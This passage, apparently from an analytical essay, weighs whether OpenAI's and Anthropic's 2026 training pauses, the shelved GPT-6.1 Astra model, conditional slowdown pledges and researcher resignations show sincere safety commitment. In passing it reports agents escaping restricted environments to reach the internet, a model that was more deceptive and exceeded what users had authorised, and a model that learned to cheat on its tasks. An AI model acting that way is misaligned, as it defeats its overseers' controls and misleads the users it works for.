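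It is much weaker evidence about anything else. Amodei wrote that the company was proud of supporting operational planning and cyber operations, and he offered the Pentagon its models at nominal cost during the transition, so Anthropic wasn't objecting to military AI in general. Anthropic also gave up its main promise about how it would build its models in the same week that it risked a great deal to limit how one customer could use them. The new version of its safety policy, without the pause pledge, had taken effect three days before Hegseth's announcement.

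### The 2026 pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The table also includes GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release.

| Act | How long it lasted | What the company did before resuming | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for release (summer) | Two weeks | Secured its research systems and extended its monitoring | Ended; smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
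| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run (summer) | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place | Restarted; some smaller experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use by its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Had AI agents attack its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
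| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model missed its planned October release | Developed a newer version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (summer) | Several weeks | Built a monitor to detect attempts to break out | Most resumed by 31 August; some awaited manual review or a better monitor |

The companies decided for themselves when they had done enough to resume. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched the weaknesses their test found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

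#### OpenAI's training pauses

No government ordered OpenAI's summer pause. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. But OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework called for slowing down once the company suspected that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it was less free to choose than the quote suggests. Ignoring the framework would have given critics an unusually clear case against the company.

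OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure for either. The delay to Astra doesn't seem to have been very long. Twenty-five days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out critical abilities, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which concluded that Astra had them and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The September incident was an early test of the new safeguards. In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff seem to have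 missed the deadline by a wide margin.

OpenAI then stopped much more than the affected run, which counts in its favour. The pause also had practical benefits. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents it set to attack its own systems had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. If OpenAI has fixed those flaws, its systems are safer, whether it acted from conviction or from fear of another scandal.

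#### The shelved model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best evidence of sincerity among the company's acts. OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for October, and it based the decision on test results. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to Mint, this wasn't the model that had got onto the internet.

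This decision carries less weight because OpenAI had other models to sell and did not go long without a new Astra. On 29 September, the day after news of the decision broke, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 17 to 47 days after the scrapped model was due, depending on the October date OpenAI had in mind.

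OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, since few businesses would want an assistant that misreports what it has done. A company using safety as cover might well have made the same choice. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report didn't identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If OpenAI published the results, it would be easier to judge how close the choice was.

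#### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic stopped using some of its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error), but disclosed this pause only on 31 August, when most of the training had resumed. On 14 August, probably during the pause, it had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because pausing some environments is much less than pausing a model. Still, readers in mid-August could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had paused nothing.

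Anthropic's delay in announcing the pause is slight evidence that it was sincere, since a pause nobody knows about wins no praise. But the company announced it two weeks after OpenAI had received some praise for a similar step, and outsiders can't tell how much training time Anthropic lost.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes sacrifices the company made before the summer's disclosures. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

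No public scandal forced Anthropic to do this, so the timing counts more in its favor than the timing of any of the pauses. A commercial motive is harder to rule out, because stronger security protects Anthropic's models from theft and a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. Anthropic also described this in a post about its own security failures, when it had a strong reason to mention earlier precautions.

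### Embarrassing incidents and share offerings

Sceptics point out that the pauses followed embarrassing incidents and came while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to tbreak, Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". OpenAI promoted the pause in its policy newsletter, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited the September pause when the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings.

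A delayed release loses revenue whatever the motive, as defenders reply, so the lost revenue alone does not establish why a company paused. A company using safety as cover might also have paused after a serious incident, because a second one could bring lawsuits and frighten investors. A 1% fall in Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion would be $15 billion, more than its second-quarter sales, so a short pause could cost less than the loss it helped prevent.

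In the invented example, suppose a serious incident raises a sincere company's chance of cancelling a product from 0.4 to 0.8, and an insincere company's chance from 0.05 to 0.5. Cancelling the product would then raise the probability that the company is sincere from 0.5 to only 0.62, compared with 0.89 without the incident. We also can't treat several pauses as separate pieces of evidence if the same run of incidents prompted them all.

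The share offerings are weaker support for the sceptics, because their timing would fit an honest company about as well as a cynical one. A company about to sell shares also wants new products and fast growth, and announcing that its models misbehave seems unlikely to attract investors. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since put off its listing until next year, though it was also raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

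OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping staff is a commercial benefit, so the pause is weaker evidence of what executives believe. The staff pressure is also mildly reassuring about OpenAI's future conduct, because a company that needs researchers who care about safety will still need them after the publicity fades.

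Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying it for a fixed period. By her standard, the 11 days in September could be enough or far too few, and outsiders can't tell which without independent checks on OpenAI's fixes.

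### Promises to slow down if rivals do

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the industry, and cites its own precautions as examples of the first. For the industry, it says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, and it presents this as a job for government and industry together. The other leading companies have also made their support for a slowdown conditional.

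An endorsement that binds a company only if its rivals agree costs it almost nothing until they do. If a sincere company has a 0.9 chance of making one and an insincere company has a 0.8 chance, the endorsement raises the probability that the company is sincere only from 0.5 to 0.53. The condition is also weak evidence of insincerity, since a company that honestly feared careless rivals would attach it too.

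A company could make the offer more costly without stopping first. It could sign a draft agreement that specifies the limits and inspections and takes effect automatically once named competitors sign. If it refused to comply after they had signed, it would clearly be in breach. It could also pay now for ways to check compliance. CSET lists tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres as an installment cost, and any agreement to limit training would probably need something like them. A company that only wanted credit for the idea would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors before anyone else did.

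In September, OpenAI made a firmer-sounding promise to respond appropriately whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It described the summer pause as an example of this commitment. OpenAI still decides what is unacceptable, but the promise constrains it somewhat, because critics will quote it if the company goes ahead after admitting that a risk is serious.

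### Researchers who resign

Relative to what they had, some researchers have risked more money than most companies have. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms when he left in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Alexander also says Jacob Coxon likely gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

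Someone only pretending to be worried would very probably have kept the money, so both cases are strong evidence of what these two men believe. They are much weaker evidence of how the companies behaved, because a sincere person can be mistaken about a danger or disagree with colleagues who have seen the same evidence. The two decisions were also not entirely independent, since Kokotajlo said in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation.

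Companies can't claim credit for these sacrifices, although they may try to benefit from them. According to the same report, AI companies used Coxon's post to draw attention to their own safety efforts. Anthropic lost an employee when he resigned, but the company didn't choose to give anything up.

Departures without a stated reason are weaker evidence still. Axios lists four people who had recently left senior positions at OpenAI connected with safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, but doesn't say why they left. The silence of those who stay is also weak evidence, since many hold shares that give them a good reason to keep any doubts to themselves.
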